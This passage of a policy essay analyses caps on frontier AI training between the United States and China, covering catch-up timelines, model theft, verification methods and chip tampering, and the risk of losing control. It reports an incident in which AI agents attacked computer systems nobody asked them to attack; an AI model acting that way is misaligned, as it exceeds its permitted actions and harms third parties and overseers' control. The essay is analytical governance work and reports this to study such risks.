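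Faster research would help the compliant state too, but not enough to cancel the effect. If both countries progressed twice as fast as in the worked example, the Americans would need 29 months to catch up instead of 22, because their lead before the cap would matter less.

The more serious possibility is that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the violator's pace doubles every year, and the compliant state starts on the same path nine months later. The compliant state stays nine months behind, but each month contains more progress, so the gap grows. Measured in months of progress at the original pace, it is about 12 when the compliant state starts, 24 a year later and 47 the year after that. Starting again would not be enough for the compliant state to catch up, because it would also need to be better at AI research than the violator.

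Real progress may not follow such a curve. Bethe's group expected warhead design to level off, and AI may also have limits that nobody has found yet. Experiments take chips and time even if AI plans them. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and an AI that does well on those may be less useful for deciding what research to do next. One year of faster progress is weak evidence of lasting acceleration, but it is enough to make a cap designed around the old pace look risky.

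Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the world stop before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI development, because governments would then have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. It is now less clear that a halt would come early enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If a cap on training came into force now, each developer would keep whatever research help its existing models could give.

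### Whether a lead would be decisive

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), by a professor who studies AI and strategy, argues that two rivals might each want early warning of the other's training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. But if the leader thought it could win a lasting monopoly, it would have little reason to accept monitoring. That problem would arise before there was any cap to break.

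None of the historical leads let one country dominate the others, which is some reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in AI would do so, especially if the other countries had nuclear weapons.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also treats turning better AI into a decisive advantage as a separate task that an American project would still have to complete. A government would have to apply its models to weapons, industry or intelligence, and some of that work requires factories and takes years. Cyberattacks would take much less time, and a short lead might matter a good deal there.

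The historical record cannot settle this, because a technology that could do most intellectual work would have no real precedent. If a nine-month lead were enough to win, a compliant state that needed 22 months to catch up would do so too late. Detecting a breach early would then be worth far more than being able to catch up.

### Models can be copied

A thief who copies a trained model's file has the complete model, whereas a country that wanted another battleship like the Yamato had to build it. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a scheme in which special hardware would enforce rules on AI chips. It notes that a state would have to tamper with many chips to train a forbidden model, but might need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of the controlled system.

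Theft could help either side. If Chinese agents stole the best American model at the start of a cap, the seven-month gap would disappear, and in the worked example the United States would need 36 months to catch up instead of 22. If American agents stole the secret Chinese model after it was discovered, the United States could catch up almost immediately. A violator would therefore keep its head start only as long as it could protect its model from every rival it had alarmed.

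Copying also makes a breach harder to undo. The Soviet Union eventually tore down its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the Americans could have seen whether it was still standing. But a government that promised to delete a forbidden model could keep a copy on hardware small enough to hide anywhere. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after someone has copied the trained model.

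### What monitors could see

For this reason Daley wants monitoring to work while training is under way, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. A large run is fairly visible, since it needs chips, power and coordination for some time before it produces anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips working for several months. If monitors noticed such a run within a few weeks of its start, the violator would not yet have a finished model.

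But Daley thinks a limit can rely on monitoring computing power only partly and only for a time. As algorithms improve, a training run that stays under the cap can produce a model the cap was meant to prevent. Some models also gain new abilities without new training, by using more computing power on each answer. Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement that would give warning of a race but not prevent one. The United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size.

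Better monitoring could also make agreement harder. Records of power use and chips might reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its data centres, and AI could extract more from them than their owner expected. A government that feared this would release less data, and its rival would then demand more access. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict over transparency, and Daley expects AI to speed it up from both directions. He suggests designing and testing methods that confirm compliance while revealing little else, but does not claim they would work against a determined state.

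Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But a state could probably still get around the first three, which need much more research. The other three could start with little preparation. If a cap came into force soon, its monitors would depend heavily on insiders like Vladimir Pasechnik coming forward, and doing so much sooner than he did.

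Chips made before an agreement are another gap. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres to stop states from building up hidden stocks. They also suggest testing a random sample of new devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. That would deter a state from rigging thousands of chips, but would probably not catch a state that needed to rig only a few.

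### Winning the race and losing control

A state that got ahead might still not gain if it could not control the AI it built. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high in an American national project to win the race and low under an international halt. They work for the institute that proposed the ban, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so other experts would put the risk lower.

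Some recent evidence supports their concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the company Hugging Face. He writes that the damage was minimal but that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic.

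A state breaking a cap would be under particular pressure to skip safety tests, since its lead would last only until the others responded. A secret project would also have fewer outside experts to notice mistakes. The known deaths from the Soviet biological programme were all on Soviet soil, but an AI system that escaped control might also cause harm in other countries.

The compliant state would face the same danger if it rushed to catch up. Matching a rival's warships is a sensible aim, but matching its unsafe AI could produce two uncontrolled systems instead of one. The other states might do better to stop the violator. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupting the project if necessary. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

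Amodei accepts that the danger is serious, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because it can be built safely. He runs a company that sells AI, which is a reason for caution about the second claim. The first claim challenges a cap more directly, since it assumes that authoritarian states would not keep to one.

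### Should states stay ready to resume?

The historical cases are a good argument for readiness. In the worked example, cutting the American response time from 12 months to one shortens the catch-up time from 46 months to 13. A potential violator that expected a response within weeks would also have less to gain from cheating.

Readiness to resume AI training may be easier to maintain than readiness for nuclear tests. American readiness to resume atmospheric tests lapsed after about 12 years, but businesses would keep paying for AI data centres under a cap on training because they would still want to run existing models. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in the United States, which would let the country respond faster to a breach. It also wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which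 might help detect a breach sooner.

Skilled staff would be harder to keep. The American weapons laboratories kept their experts during the moratorium because they had related work for them to do, but the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would rule out much of the related work in AI. Researchers could still study safety or build narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but their knowledge of how to train the largest models would gradually go out of date.

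The objection to readiness is that it helps states breach an agreement faster as well as respond to a breach faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own plan, which leaves existing chips in use, a state that decided to flout the agreement might build dangerous AI before anyone could stop it. If the parties instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

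Destroying the chips would make AI more like battleships, which took years to build where everyone could watch, so the country with the most industry would have time to respond. Keeping them would make AI more like Soviet nuclear testing in 1961, which could restart within days. Neither arrangement always favours the compliant state. If the chips were destroyed, a single hidden cluster would be worth far more, because no one else could train anything for years.

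Preparations can also look like a plan to cheat. American officials feared in 1961 that the tunnelling in Nevada would look that way. A data centre full of chips, with a training run planned and staff on call, would raise the same suspicion. Each government might then prepare a little more because the other had, until both expected the cap to fail.

States could reduce this problem by choosing preparations that are of little use for racing, such as training inspectors, testing monitoring equipment and securing their computer networks against more capable AI. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed vaccines and detectors, which served the same purpose. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, since some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than protection against them. Even so, better defences would help a compliant state during the months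 when it was behind.

American proposals in late 2026 mostly tried to slow AI without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly argues that it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers "pacing", or adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but warns that nobody has settled what this means in practice.

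In one version of a limit, proposed in Amodei's November essay, American law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast frontier AI advances. He also wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. This would preserve American readiness, but at China's expense. China's government had already dismissed his September essay, which asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

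The speed limit on self-improvement would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. American models lead China's by seven months. Even if a wait stopped all American progress, which it would not, and China did not slow down, the United States would still be ahead after two 90-day waits, or about six months.
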